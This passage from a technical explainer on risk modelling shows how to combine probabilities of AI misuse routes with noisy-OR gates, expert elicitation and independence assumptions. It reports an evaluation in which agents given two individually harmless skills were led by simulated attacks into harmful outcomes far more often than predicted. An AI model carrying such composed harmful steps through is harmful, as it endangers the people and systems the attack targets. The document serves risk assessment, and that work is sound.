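When an evaluator has a reason to divide a route, the parts' probabilities should still combine to give the original estimate. If a 20% route consists of two independent, equally likely variants, each should have a probability of about 10.6%, not 20%. The evaluator can check the division by recombining the parts and comparing the result with a direct estimate of the whole route. Murray and colleagues explain why the direct estimate is sometimes better. Experts who judge a whole stage can draw on everything they know about how often it succeeds,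 while a detailed breakdown inevitably leaves out some possibilities. The experts may also imagine different mechanisms for each part, so that the combined figure describes no coherent scenario.

The number of entries matters even more when each route is a combination of components. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies add-on skills, packages that let an AI agent perform particular jobs. The paper's formula for total risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N, where N is the number of possible paths through a set of skills and r is the average risk per path. This has the same form as a noisy-OR with equal probabilities.

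Ten skills make 90 ordered pairs, and if each pair carried a 1% risk, the formula would give a combined risk of 60%. Twenty skills make 380 pairs and would give 98%. But each of the ten skills appears in 18 of the 90 pairs, so the pairs are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Xie and colleagues describe the formula as an approximation, not a claim that real failures are independent.

The opposite mistake is to leave out real routes. Jackson and colleagues report a concern among the experts at their workshop that many current methods cover only some of the possible scenarios and so produce lower bounds. Evaluators who merge duplicates should therefore still keep routes that are unlikely but distinct. If they can't describe these routes separately, they can include them in the leak.

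### Capabilities that work better together

A noisy-OR underestimates risk when capabilities have synergy, meaning that together they achieve more than the formula predicts from their separate effects. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) argues that the greatest risks come from AI agents with a combination of dangerous capabilities. It gives synergy as a reason to model several measures of danger jointly, which it lists as an open problem.

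Xie and colleagues measured the effect of one kind of combination. In 150 simulated cases, they gave agents skill A alone, skill B alone, or both, and recorded how often a harmful result followed. They tested nine AI models and ran each case five times. The table below compares some of their results with the noisy-OR prediction:

| AI model | A alone | B alone | Noisy-OR prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
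| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Average of all nine | 0.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 33.6% |

For GPT-5.5, the actual rate was 30 times the prediction. The sufficiency test would have given a reason not to use a noisy-OR here, because skill A never produced the result alone. Xie and colleagues also counted a run with both skills as harmful only if each skill did its part and the second used the first's output. The pair therefore worked mainly as two steps under an AND gate.

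The prediction was close for Claude Opus 4.6, but this doesn't mean the skills were independent alternatives for that model. Opus 4.6 seldom completed the combination, although the skills and the scoring were the same as for GPT-5.5. Explicit instructions to use both skills raised its rate only to 4.1%. The strength of a synergy can depend on the system that uses the components, so an evaluator can't safely apply one model's figure to another.

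A separate test by Xie and colleagues found an example of a complement. The output of one skill, harmless by itself, raised the average success rate of a later harmful step from 1.1% to 83.9% across five models. This violates Henrion's second condition, that a cause's chance of success must not depend on which other causes are present.

These experiments show that testing components one at a time can miss most of a risk. Their percentages do not transfer to misuse estimates, because the experiments tested add-on skills, not the models' own capabilities, and simulated attacks that exploit an agent, not deliberate misuse by its user.

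A combination of skills can look suspicious without involving synergy. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) automatically screened 211,575 pairs of skills that had each passed inspection alone. The screen flagged 22% of the pairs because their joint permissions matched a forbidden pattern, but a human audit of a sample suggested that only about 18% of the matches were real risks. In another test, they kept a harmful request the same and changed only which skills were installed. Models complied most often when no skills were installed. An evaluator who had tested only the pairs might have attributed the compliance to the combination, even though the model would have complied without it.

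### Models that allow for synergy

The simplest remedy is to include a complement's help in the probability of the route it improves. If route A succeeds 10% of the time without capability C and 20% of the time with it, and the system has both, the evaluator can enter 20% for route A without entering C separately. This is enough to estimate the system's current risk, but not how much a safeguard against C would reduce it. It also becomes cumbersome if C improves several routes.

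An explicit AND branch keeps the combination visible. The evaluator adds a route to the OR gate that is open only when the system has both capabilities, and gives it a probability of its own, p_AB:

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B) × (1 − p_AB)

To match the GPT-5.5 results, p_AB would have to be 47.3%. For Opus 4.6 it would have to be slightly below zero, because the observed rate with both skills was lower than with B alone. The difference is about three runs in 750, so the evaluator could reasonably set p_AB to zero. A real negative effect, where one capability interferes with another, would need a different model, because adding a route to an OR gate can never lower the result.

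In the three-route example, suppose that A and B together succeed 50% of the time, instead of the noisy-OR estimate of 36%. The extra branch must then have a probability of 21.9%. With route C included, the overall chance of harm is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%, compared with 48.8% without the synergy.

A full probability table can represent any pattern, including interference. It is practical for three capabilities, but with ten, the evaluator has to test 45 pairs as well as the larger combinations. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous the complete system is needs just the entry in which every capability is present. Testers can sometimes measure that directly by letting participants use the whole system on a safe substitute for the task. The remaining entries show what would happen if a safeguard removed one or more capabilities.

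The recursive noisy-OR is a compromise between the table and the basic formula. The evaluator supplies figures for the combinations that someone has tested, and a rule fills in the larger ones from the smaller. For three capabilities with no leak, the rule is

P(A, B and C together) = 1 − [(1 − P_AB) × (1 − P_AC) × (1 − P_BC)] / [(1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B) × (1 − p_C)]

Here P_AB is the total probability of harm when the system has A and B but not C, so it includes the chance that either works alone. If all three pairs match the noisy-OR prediction, the rule reduces to the basic formula and gives 48.8%. If A and B together reach 50% and the other pairs stay at 36%, it gives 60%, the same as the AND branch.

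The recursive rule can give a badly wrong estimate when capabilities overlap. Suppose that all three routes always succeed or fail together, so that any pair has the same 20% chance of success as a single route. The correct answer for all three is also 20%, but the rule gives 1 − 0.8³ / 0.8³, which is zero. An evaluator should therefore use the rule only where the evidence suggests that capabilities reinforce one another.

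## Setting the probability for each capability

Even with the right gate, a combined estimate is only as accurate as its sufficiency probabilities. Tests of AI systems rarely measure these directly and usually produce a score instead, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system solved. Converting that score into the probability that a particular actor succeeds on a particular route takes several steps, most of which rely on expert judgment.

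### Why a score is not a probability of success

Cybench is a benchmark of 40 competition-style hacking puzzles. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues credit Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, with solving 55% of them. That score depends on how hard the puzzles are. If the benchmark's makers added 20 easy puzzles and the model solved them all, its score would rise from 22 out of 40 to 42 out of 60, or 70%, although the model had not changed. So 55% is neither the model's chance of solving a new puzzle, which depends on that puzzle's difficulty, nor the chance that an attacker using the model will succeed.

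In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues point out that capability benchmarks also often miss the attacker's behavior, the particular target and the exact path to harm, which do much to decide whether a real attempt succeeds. One score may reflect several capabilities, which makes it hard to tell which route it is evidence for.

The real chance of success may be lower than the score if the test was easier than a real target, as with AISI's undefended test network. It may also be higher, because an actor can pick an easy target or run the system many times. A system that completes a task in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent runs.

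Murray and colleagues therefore treat a score as a risk indicator, meaning evidence that experts can use to estimate a probability. They ask how likely an attacker would be to succeed with an AI system that could do certain tasks on the benchmark.

### Fixing the actor, the attempt and the period

Experts can answer that question only if they know who is attempting what. Murray and colleagues define each of their nine scenarios by an actor, a target and a vector, which is the sequence of events that leads to the harm. They place actors on a five-level scale from hobbyists to the most capable states. Two of the scenarios involve the same kind of criminal group but different targets, small companies in one and large companies in the other, and each has its own probabilities.

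The outcome needs an equally precise definition. In his apple-tree model, Henrion defined permanent damage as a 60% fall in fruit production in the current year and a 15% fall in every later year. Without such a definition, two experts who agree about the facts may still give different probabilities.

The evaluator also has to keep the units straight. The four factors in the cyber models each have a different one:

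| Factor | Unit |
|---|---|
| Number of actors | Actors |
| Number of attempts | Attempts per actor per year |
| Probability of success | Successes per attempt |
| Damage | Dollars per success |

Multiplied together, they give dollars per year. In a noisy-OR, every route's probability has to be in the same unit.

Suppose one team reports that route A succeeds on 5% of attempts, and another that route B has a 20% chance of succeeding within a year. Entering both figures in the formula gives 24%, which is neither a probability per attempt nor a probability per year. If the actor attempts route A four times a year and the attempts are independent, its annual probability is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The combined annual probability is then 34.8%. But the attempts may not be independent. An actor who fails once for lack of skill will probably fail again, which would put route A's annual probability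 closer to 5%.

The sufficiency probability describes a single actor, but a decision-maker may want the probability that at least one actor in a population succeeds. The two are easy to confuse. If 1,000 actors each have an independent 0.1% chance of success in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

### Choosing an indicator

Murray and colleagues considered 24 cyber benchmarks. They wanted realistic tasks that current systems could not yet solve, so that the indicator would still register progress. They also required fixed scoring rules and a way to rank tasks by difficulty. These criteria ruled out most of the benchmarks, many of which used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model to grade the answers. For their first results they used Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities that a system has to find, exploit or patch.

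Their indicator is the hardest task a system can complete in a single try, so experts can think about a concrete ability instead of a percentage. They ranked the Cybench puzzles by the fastest human team's time on each one. They admit this measure is noisy, since a puzzle can take a long time because it is tedious rather than hard. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, merged the four lists and compared the result with an expert's ranking of some tasks.

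Neither benchmark covers social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people to gain access, so the experts had to extrapolate from technical tasks for steps that depend on it. The same problem arises in a noisy-OR when one route has a closely matched test and another has none. Both probabilities enter the formula in the same way, so the evaluator has to record which one is mostly guesswork.

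This method lets evaluators reuse the experts' estimates when a better system appears. The experts give a separate estimate for each of several difficulty levels, so an evaluator can look up the one for the hardest task the new system solves. In the cyber models, "state of the art" means the best benchmark results of October 2025, but the experts also estimated the risk from a system that could do every task. Distinguishing between systems that can all do every task requires a harder benchmark.

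An indicator can also predict something other than a probability. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues that estimates how much AI reduces the resources needed for an attack's bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of the attacker's total resources. Such an estimate is relevant to choosing between an OR and a CHOICE gate, not to setting a route's sufficiency probability.

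### Asking the experts

Murray and colleagues obtained the probabilities using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasoning and then revise. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part, and applied the protocol to one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies.

Each expert first worked alone. For each risk factor and difficulty level, they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their percentage confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. Murray and colleagues cite evidence that letting experts set their own confidence level reduces bias. The experts also wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the estimates in an online workshop run by people with strong forecasting records, before each gave a second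 and final set of estimates alone.

The scenario has ten risk factors with five difficulty levels each, so every expert had to provide 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. Murray and colleagues say that the process takes weeks or months. To shorten it, they did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. A noisy-OR with three routes and five difficulty levels would need only 16 estimates, 15 for the routes and one for the leak.

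Henrion used a quicker method with a single expert. The expert first described each probability in words, such as "unlikely" or "a toss-up", and then chose a number from a short list that included 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Such a coarse scale is often precise enough, but Henrion warns that 0 and 0.01 can have drastically different effects. In a noisy-OR with 50 routes, the combined probability is 0 if every route is set to 0, but 0.39 if every route is set to 0.01.

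### Fitting a distribution

The formula needs a single number for each route. That number should be the mean, the average of all the values an expert considers possible, weighted by how likely each one is. An expert's best guess is usually the wrong number to use. According to Murray and colleagues, experts who give a central estimate tend to report the mode, the value they think most likely. The mean is higher than the mode when the range of possible values stretches further upward than downward.

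Suppose that an expert's best guess for a route is 20%, and that the expert is 90% confident that the true figure is between 6% and 58%. Murray and colleagues represent such answers with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that covers only values from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape. Here α = 2 and β = 5 fit the expert's answers:

mode = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2) = 1/5 = 20%

mean = α / (α + β) = 2/7 = 28.6%

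If all three routes have this distribution and the errors in their estimates are independent, the combined probability is 1 − (5/7)³, or 63.6%. Using the three best guesses instead gives 48.8%, almost 15 points too low.

Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution for quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers. It is related to the beta distribution and has a lowest value a, a mode m and a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6. If the damage from an attack could range from $0.5 million to $6 million and is most likely $1 million, the mean is $1.75 million.

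The beta distribution also shows how little a few test runs establish about a system's success rate. If an evaluator starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, three successes in ten runs give a beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 8. Its middle 90% spans 14% to 56%. This range reflects uncertainty about the success rate on the test, but not about what the test implies for a real attempt.

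Murray and colleagues combine the experts' estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, calculating the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round they pick one expert at random and draw every input from that expert's distributions. This preserves the differences between consistently pessimistic and consistently optimistic experts. If one expert gives 10% for each of three routes and another gives 30%, their combined probabilities are 27% and 66%. Averaging their answers first would hide this disagreement, producing 20% for each route and a single result of 49%.

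### What the experts and the language models estimated

The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder. This disagreement matters less for a noisy-OR, which takes only probabilities, than for the expected harm an evaluator later calculates from it.

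Experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some were about as confident in their unusual estimates as in their others. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

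A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every difficulty level of one factor.

Because nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, Murray and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with a language model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of a cybersecurity expert and asked it to estimate from each point of view. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together, so two quantities that are each 70% lower have a product that is 91% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total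 risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly because five descriptions of an expert are less varied than nine people. They sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI system that could do a harder task, even though they were told it could do all the easier tasks too. An evaluator can detect this inconsistency automatically by checking whether the probability ever falls as difficulty rises.

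The close match on probabilities suggests that a language model could supply a first draft of the inputs to a noisy-OR. But it shows only that the language model's estimates resemble those of these nine people on one scenario. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI misuse is too scarce to validate such models properly.

In their models, AI available in 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, because the science is new and the method has known limitations. They consider the results more useful for comparing scenarios and finding exactly where experts disagree.

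### Starting from a trial instead of a benchmark

An evaluator can reduce the guesswork by starting from an experiment on people. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers how risk would change if a controlled trial found that AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to carry out a specified kind of difficult laboratory work. Such a result is closer to a sufficiency probability than a benchmark score is, because it is based on people completing a task with the system's help.

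Righetti's model has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share whom existing defenses would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for people with different levels of training. The trial result directly changes only the second, which rises from about 1% to about 11% for science and engineering graduates. He also assumes that AI could help with planning and that more people would try.

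He estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if no one took further precautions. Six subject-matter experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own values. Their median estimates put the increase at 0.1% to 0.6%.

Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI assistance and 0.15% to 13% with it. The ranges overlap, but this does not mean that the AI might make no difference, because the two estimates share uncertain inputs. For example, both depend on the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. If that chance is half of what he assumes, both estimates fall by half and their ratio stays the same.

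These results cannot go into a noisy-OR as sufficiency probabilities. They are annual probabilities for everyone who might attempt an attack, and already include how many people would try. The parameters also describe successive stages, which the model multiplies together, rather than alternative routes. To use this kind of trial for a single route, an evaluator would take the success rates from the trial itself and keep the number of attempts separate.

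### Counting the baseline only once

Trial success rates and many expert estimates already include the leak, as the apple-tree expert's figures do. Henrion's version of the formula removes the leak during the calculation. Díez's version treats the leak as a separate, anonymous cause, so each listed cause needs a probability that excludes it.

Drużdżel's lecture slides *“Canonical” Models* give the question to ask an expert for each version. For Henrion's, the expert states how likely the effect is when one cause is present and every other cause in the model is absent. For Díez's, the expert also assumes that all causes outside the model are absent. Using answers to Henrion's question in Díez's formula produces an estimate that is too high.

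Suppose that the actor has a 10% chance of success without the system, that the leak includes nothing else, and that experts give a 20% chance of success with each of the three routes. If the experts' figures include the baseline, then out of every 100 attempts, 10 would succeed without AI and 90 would fail. With route A, 20 succeed. The route has turned 10 of the 90 failures into successes, so its own sufficiency probability is

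(0.2 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 1 − 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.111

The combined probability with all three routes is

1 − 0.9 × (0.8 / 0.9)³ = 0.368

An evaluator who enters 0.2 for each route and then adds the leak gets

1 − 0.9 × 0.8³ = 0.539

This counts the baseline four times, once as the leak and once in each route, and raises the apparent uplift from 26.8 percentage points to 43.9. Dropping the leak but keeping the 20% figures gives a total probability of 48.8%, which still counts the baseline three times. Subtracting 10 points from each route's 20% gives a total of 34.4%, which is slightly too low. Each route's probability should be the share of failures it prevents, and only 90 of every 100 attempts fail at baseline.

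The size of the mistake depends on the baseline, which is the actor's chance of success without AI. If the baseline were only 1%, double-counting it would give 49.3% instead of the correct 47.8%. The mistake is therefore most serious for skilled actors, who have a higher baseline.

Trial results always need the conversion, because testers cannot remove the participants' own ability. When asking experts, the evaluator can avoid it by wording the question appropriately. For a misuse estimate, a version of Díez's question could be: "Suppose that this actor would fail without the system. If the actor makes one attempt of up to three months and uses the system only for route A, what is the chance of success?" The evaluator can put the answer directly into the basic formula.

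The conversion also exposes some errors. If an expert ignores a 10% baseline and gives 3.3% for a route, the calculation produces a sufficiency probability of about −7%, which is impossible, so the evaluator should check the estimate with the expert. A negative value calculated from trial data might be due to chance, or it might mean that the system hindered the participants, which a noisy-OR cannot represent.

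### How well people supply the numbers

In an experiment where the true relationship was a noisy-OR, people seemed to answer Díez's question more accurately than Henrion's, which is some evidence for preferring it. They also did better estimating noisy-OR parameters than filling in the complete probability table. A likely reason is that a person has to imagine only one cause at work, with everything else absent, instead of judging many combinations.

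However, the experiment assumed that the noisy-OR was the right model, so it supports the choice of question but not the choice of formula. Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2006) tested the formula with an algorithm that finds the noisy-MAX closest to an existing probability table, and found a good fit for up to half of the tables in three practical networks. *Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks* (Zagorecki and Druzdzel, 2013), a later version of the study, limits that figure to two of the three networks. Zagorecki and Druzdzel found good fits both in tables that experts had supplied and in tables learned from data, so the result is not only due to how experts think.

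*A Score-and-Search Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Noisy-OR Relations* (2020) also reports a significant number of noisy-OR relations in standard test networks, but none of these networks described AI misuse.

A poor fit does not always hurt performance much. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* compares a real, hand-built network with a noisy-OR version and notes that there was little evidence on how the substitution affects performance. Such comparisons have generally found only a minor effect. Later analysis showed that careless use of noisy-OR can still make a network perform substantially worse and produce poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 30% chance do not happen about 30% of the time.

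With enough data, an evaluator could estimate the parameters without asking anyone. The *Score-and-Search* paper tested this on artificial networks whose true noisy-OR parameters were known. For an effect with three causes, its algorithm had a median relative error of 21% after 100 cases and 7% after 1,000. For a sufficiency probability of 20%, these are errors of about 4 and 1.4 percentage points. An older method, expectation-maximization, had a median error of more than 100% even with 1,000 cases. The choice of algorithm can therefore matter more than a tenfold increase in data. These results are only for cases designed to follow the noisy-OR.

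## The independence assumption and how a shared skill breaks it

The noisy-OR formula can give the wrong total even when every route's probability is exactly right. It multiplies the chances that the routes fail, which is valid only if the failures are independent. This assumption is easy to confuse with two others:

- Presence: a system that has one capability is neither more nor less likely to have the others.
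- Success: when an actor uses several capabilities, success on one route makes success on another neither more nor less likely.
- Estimation error: an evaluator who has overestimated one route is no more likely to have overestimated the others.

The noisy-OR gate itself only requires the assumption that capabilities succeed or fail independently. Whether their presence is independent matters when the evaluator does not know which capabilities the system has, and whether estimation errors are independent matters when the evaluator is unsure of the probabilities.

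### Capabilities that occur together

The gate starts from a known set of capabilities. An evaluator who wants to forecast the risk from an untested system has no such set, and has to allow for the chance r_i that the system will have capability i. Route i then fails if the capability is missing, or if it is present but not enough:

P(route i fails) = (1 − r_i) + r_i × (1 − p_i) = 1 − r_i × p_i

Multiplying these chances across the routes gives the probability of no harm only if the capabilities are present independently. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 1993) uses the same calculation for diseases that a patient may have. It lists the independence of the diseases as an assumption separate from the noisy-OR gate.

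Suppose that each of three capabilities has a 25% chance of being present and, if present, an 80% chance of being sufficient. Each route then has a 20% chance overall, and if presence is independent the combined probability is again 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. But the three capabilities might always appear together, perhaps because the same training produces them. In that case the system has all three with probability 25% and otherwise has none:

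0.25 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.248

The combined probability is about half as large, although the gate is correct in both calculations.

Testing the system for all three capabilities removes this problem, because how often they occur together no longer matters once the evaluator knows whether each is present. If a test shows only that capability A is present, the combined probability still depends on the assumption, rising to 87.2% under independence and to 99.2% if the capabilities always occur together.

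Heckerman and Shwe's experiment shows how much independence assumptions alone can matter. They ran three diagnostic models on 20 difficult hospital cases, using the same underlying probabilities but different independence assumptions. In one case, the noisy-OR model gave five diseases a probability above 50%. The model that evaluated each disease in isolation did so for 43 of the 50 leading candidates, and the model that allowed only one disease at a time did so for none. Overall, the noisy-OR model agreed best with the established diagnoses, though it still differed from them substantially.

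### Capabilities that rest on the same skill

Now suppose that the system has all three capabilities and the actor uses them all. Success on each route depends partly on a shared skill, G, such as the ability to work out why an earlier attempt went wrong. The skill is available in 20% of attempts. Each route works 80% of the time with it and 5% of the time without it, so each still has the same overall probability as before:

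0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2

With the skill, at least one route works in 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, of attempts. Without it, at least one works in 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The combined probability is the average of the two, weighted by how often each case occurs:

0.2 × 0.992 + 0.8 × 0.142625 = 0.3125

The noisy-OR formula gives 48.8% for the same three routes. The chance that all three succeed changes even more, from 0.8% to 10.25%:

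| Routes that succeed | Independent routes | Routes with a shared skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 68.75% |
| Exactly one | 38.4% | 12.75% |
| Exactly two | 9.6% | 8.25% |
| All three | 0.8% | 10.25% |

On average, 0.6 routes succeed per attempt in both columns, but the shared skill concentrates the successes in fewer attempts. Testing one route at a time would give a 20% success rate for every route in both columns, so it could not distinguish the two situations.

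The routes are dependent because the result on one is evidence about the skill. Before the attempt, the chance that the actor has the skill is 20%. If route A works, it rises to 0.16 / 0.2, or 80%, and route B's chance of success becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65

If route A fails, the chance that the actor has the skill falls to 5%, and route B's chance of success falls to 8.75%. Once an evaluator knows whether the actor has the skill (G), A's result gives no further information about B, so the routes are conditionally independent given G.

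The formula therefore gives the right answer within each case, 99.2% with the skill and 14.3% without it. The error comes from averaging each route's chances across the two cases before combining the routes, which gives 20% per route and 48.8% overall. Combining the routes within each case and then averaging the results gives the correct figure of 31.25%.

How large the error is depends on how much difference the skill makes. In this table, every route still has a 20% chance overall and the skill is still available in 20% of attempts:

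| Success with the skill | Success without it | At least one route works | All three work | B works, given that A does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 48.8% | 0.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 43.9% | 2.7% | 31.3% |
| 80% | 5% | 31.3% | 10.3% | 65% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

In the last row, success depends entirely on the skill, so three routes are no better than one. A modest skill effect, as in the second row, lowers the combined probability by only about five percentage points. How strongly real AI capabilities depend on shared skills is an empirical question.

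The shared skill would be an extra node in Heckerman's network, with an arrow to each hidden success event. Murray and colleagues suggest adding such a node when an attacker's skill affects several steps.

A shared skill may not be visible in records of past incidents. Among harmful incidents, explaining away makes the routes' successes look negatively related, which almost cancels the positive dependence that the skill creates. Route A succeeds in 64% of all harmful incidents (0.2 / 0.3125) and in 65% of those where route B succeeds. An investigator with only these records might conclude that the routes were unrelated, although in the full set of attempts B's success more than triples A's chance of success.

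### Errors that affect every estimate

Even if the routes succeed independently, the evaluator's estimates of their probabilities may share an error. For example, all three estimates might come from one benchmark that is much easier than a real attempt.

With the beta distribution fitted earlier for each of three routes, the combined probability is 63.6% if the errors are independent. If instead the three true probabilities are always equal, so that one error affects them all, it is

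1 − (5/7) × (6/8) × (7/9) = 0.583

Shared errors also make the combined probability more uncertain. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically lies from its average, is 14 percentage points with independent errors and 23 with shared ones. Independent errors partly cancel out, because an overestimate of one route can offset an underestimate of another.

Murray and colleagues draw all the inputs from one expert at a time, which accounts only for errors on which the experts differ. If every expert trusts the same misleading benchmark, the simulation will understate the uncertainty.

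A shared estimation error has much the same mathematical effect as a shared skill, because both involve an unknown that raises or lowers several probabilities together. The difference between them becomes important when there are many actors. Suppose 100 actors each make one attempt in the shared-skill example. If G is a skill that some people have and others lack, about 31 actors should succeed. If G is instead a feature of the AI system, and the evaluator does not know whether the system has it, there is a 20% chance that about 99 actors succeed and an 80% chance that about 14 do. The expected number is 31 in both cases, but the second carries a substantial risk of a far worse outcome. More testing could settle whether the system has the feature, but it would not remove differences in skill between actors.

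### Why independence overstates an OR and understates an AND

The direction of the error in the example follows from two assumptions, whatever the specific numbers: the routes are independent once the skill is known, and more skill never makes any route less likely to work. This holds for any number of skill levels.

Let f_A(G) be the chance that route A succeeds at skill level G, define f_B(G) the same way for route B, and let E stand for the average over all skill levels, weighted by how common each level is. Route A's overall chance of success is p_A = E[f_A(G)], and route B's is p_B = E[f_B(G)]. The chance that both succeed is E[f_A(G) × f_B(G)], because the routes are independent at each level.

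Chebyshev's association inequality states that when two quantities rise together, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. Jakubowski (2020), in *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality*, gives a short proof, which here amounts to drawing two actors at random, with skill levels G and G′. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is

E[f_A(G) × f_B(G)] − p_A × p_B = ½ × E[(f_A(G) − f_A(G′)) × (f_B(G) − f_B(G′))]

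The more skilled of the two actors has at least as good a chance on both routes. The two differences on the right therefore never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. Hence

P(A and B) ≥ p_A × p_B

which means that the independence assumption understates an AND, or at best gets it exactly right.

For an OR, the relevant quantities are the chances of failure, 1 − f_A(G) and 1 − f_B(G). These both fall as skill rises, so they also move together and the same inequality applies:

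P(neither) ≥ (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B)

Subtracting each side from 1 reverses the inequality, so the true chance that at least one route works is no higher than the noisy-OR formula gives.

In the shared-skill example, two randomly chosen actors differ in skill 32% of the time, and when they do, their chances of success differ by 0.75 on each route. Shared skill therefore raises the chance that A and B both work by ½ × 0.32 × 0.75², or 0.09, from 4% to 13%. It lowers the chance that at least one works by the same amount, from 36% to 27%.

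The same argument covers a third route if f_A(G) × f_B(G) replaces f_A(G), because that product also never falls as skill rises. The evaluator can add further routes in the same way. An actor's chance of success without AI probably rises with skill too, so the leak is often correlated with the listed routes.

Jakubowski also proves that the gap is zero only if one of the two chances does not vary, so any skill that affects both routes makes the formula at least slightly wrong. He notes that the inequality is a key step in proving a similar result for several independent variables. That result covers several independent skills, as long as none of them hurts any route.

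The inequality also applies when an evaluator estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of success by the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the relationship between the probability of success and the number of actors, although a higher chance of success might attract more actors. Suppose it is equally likely that there will be 100 attempts with a 1% success rate or 300 attempts with a 5% success rate. The expected number of successes is (1 + 15) / 2, or 8. Multiplying the average number of attempts, 200, by the average success rate, 3%, gives only 6.

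### The same problem in redundant software

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. A system that works whenever at least one version works is an OR of the versions, just as an attempt with several routes is an OR of the routes.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote versions of a program from the same specification without communicating. Among the 24 versions that ever failed, failures were still strongly correlated, and versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

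*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* summarizes a theoretical explanation from Eckhardt and Lee (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, so programs written separately still tend to fail on the same ones. Redundant systems are therefore less reliable on average than independence implies, and the gap grows as difficulty varies more between inputs. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes the same effect for components whose chance of failure varies with the operating environment.

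In the shared-skill example, the success rate varies between actors rather than between inputs. It is 80% for some actors and 5% for others, and its variance is 0.09, which equals the gap in the previous calculation.

An attacker's routes can be correlated even if skill plays no part. A poorly defended target may make every route easier. A gap in an AI system's knowledge could cause several routes to fail together, much as ambiguities in a specification can lead several programmers into the same mistake. So two teams that separately test routes with no steps in common have not shown that the routes are independent.

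### Models with both alternatives and steps

A shared skill lowers an OR and raises an AND. When a model contains both, the overall effect can go in either direction.

Suppose that a job has two necessary steps, and that the actor can complete each step by either of two routes. All four routes depend on the skill as before, with success rates of 80% with it and 5% without it. Under independence, each step succeeds 36% of the time and the whole job succeeds 0.36², or 13.0%, of the time. With the shared skill, each step succeeds only 27% of the time, but the job succeeds more often than the independent calculation implies:

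0.2 × 0.96² + 0.8 × 0.0975² = 0.192

Here 0.96 and 0.0975 are the chances of completing a step with and without the skill. Each step is less likely to succeed, but the two steps now tend to succeed in the same attempts. An actor who has completed one step has a 71% chance of completing the other.

The direction of the error depends on how many routes each step has:

| Routes per step | Job succeeds, assuming independence | Job succeeds, with the shared skill |
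|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 24.1% |

Assuming independence understates the risk when each step has one or two routes, because the error in the AND is larger than the error in the ORs. With three or more routes per step, the error in the ORs is larger and the assumption overstates the risk. An evaluator who knows only that the model has both kinds of gate can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

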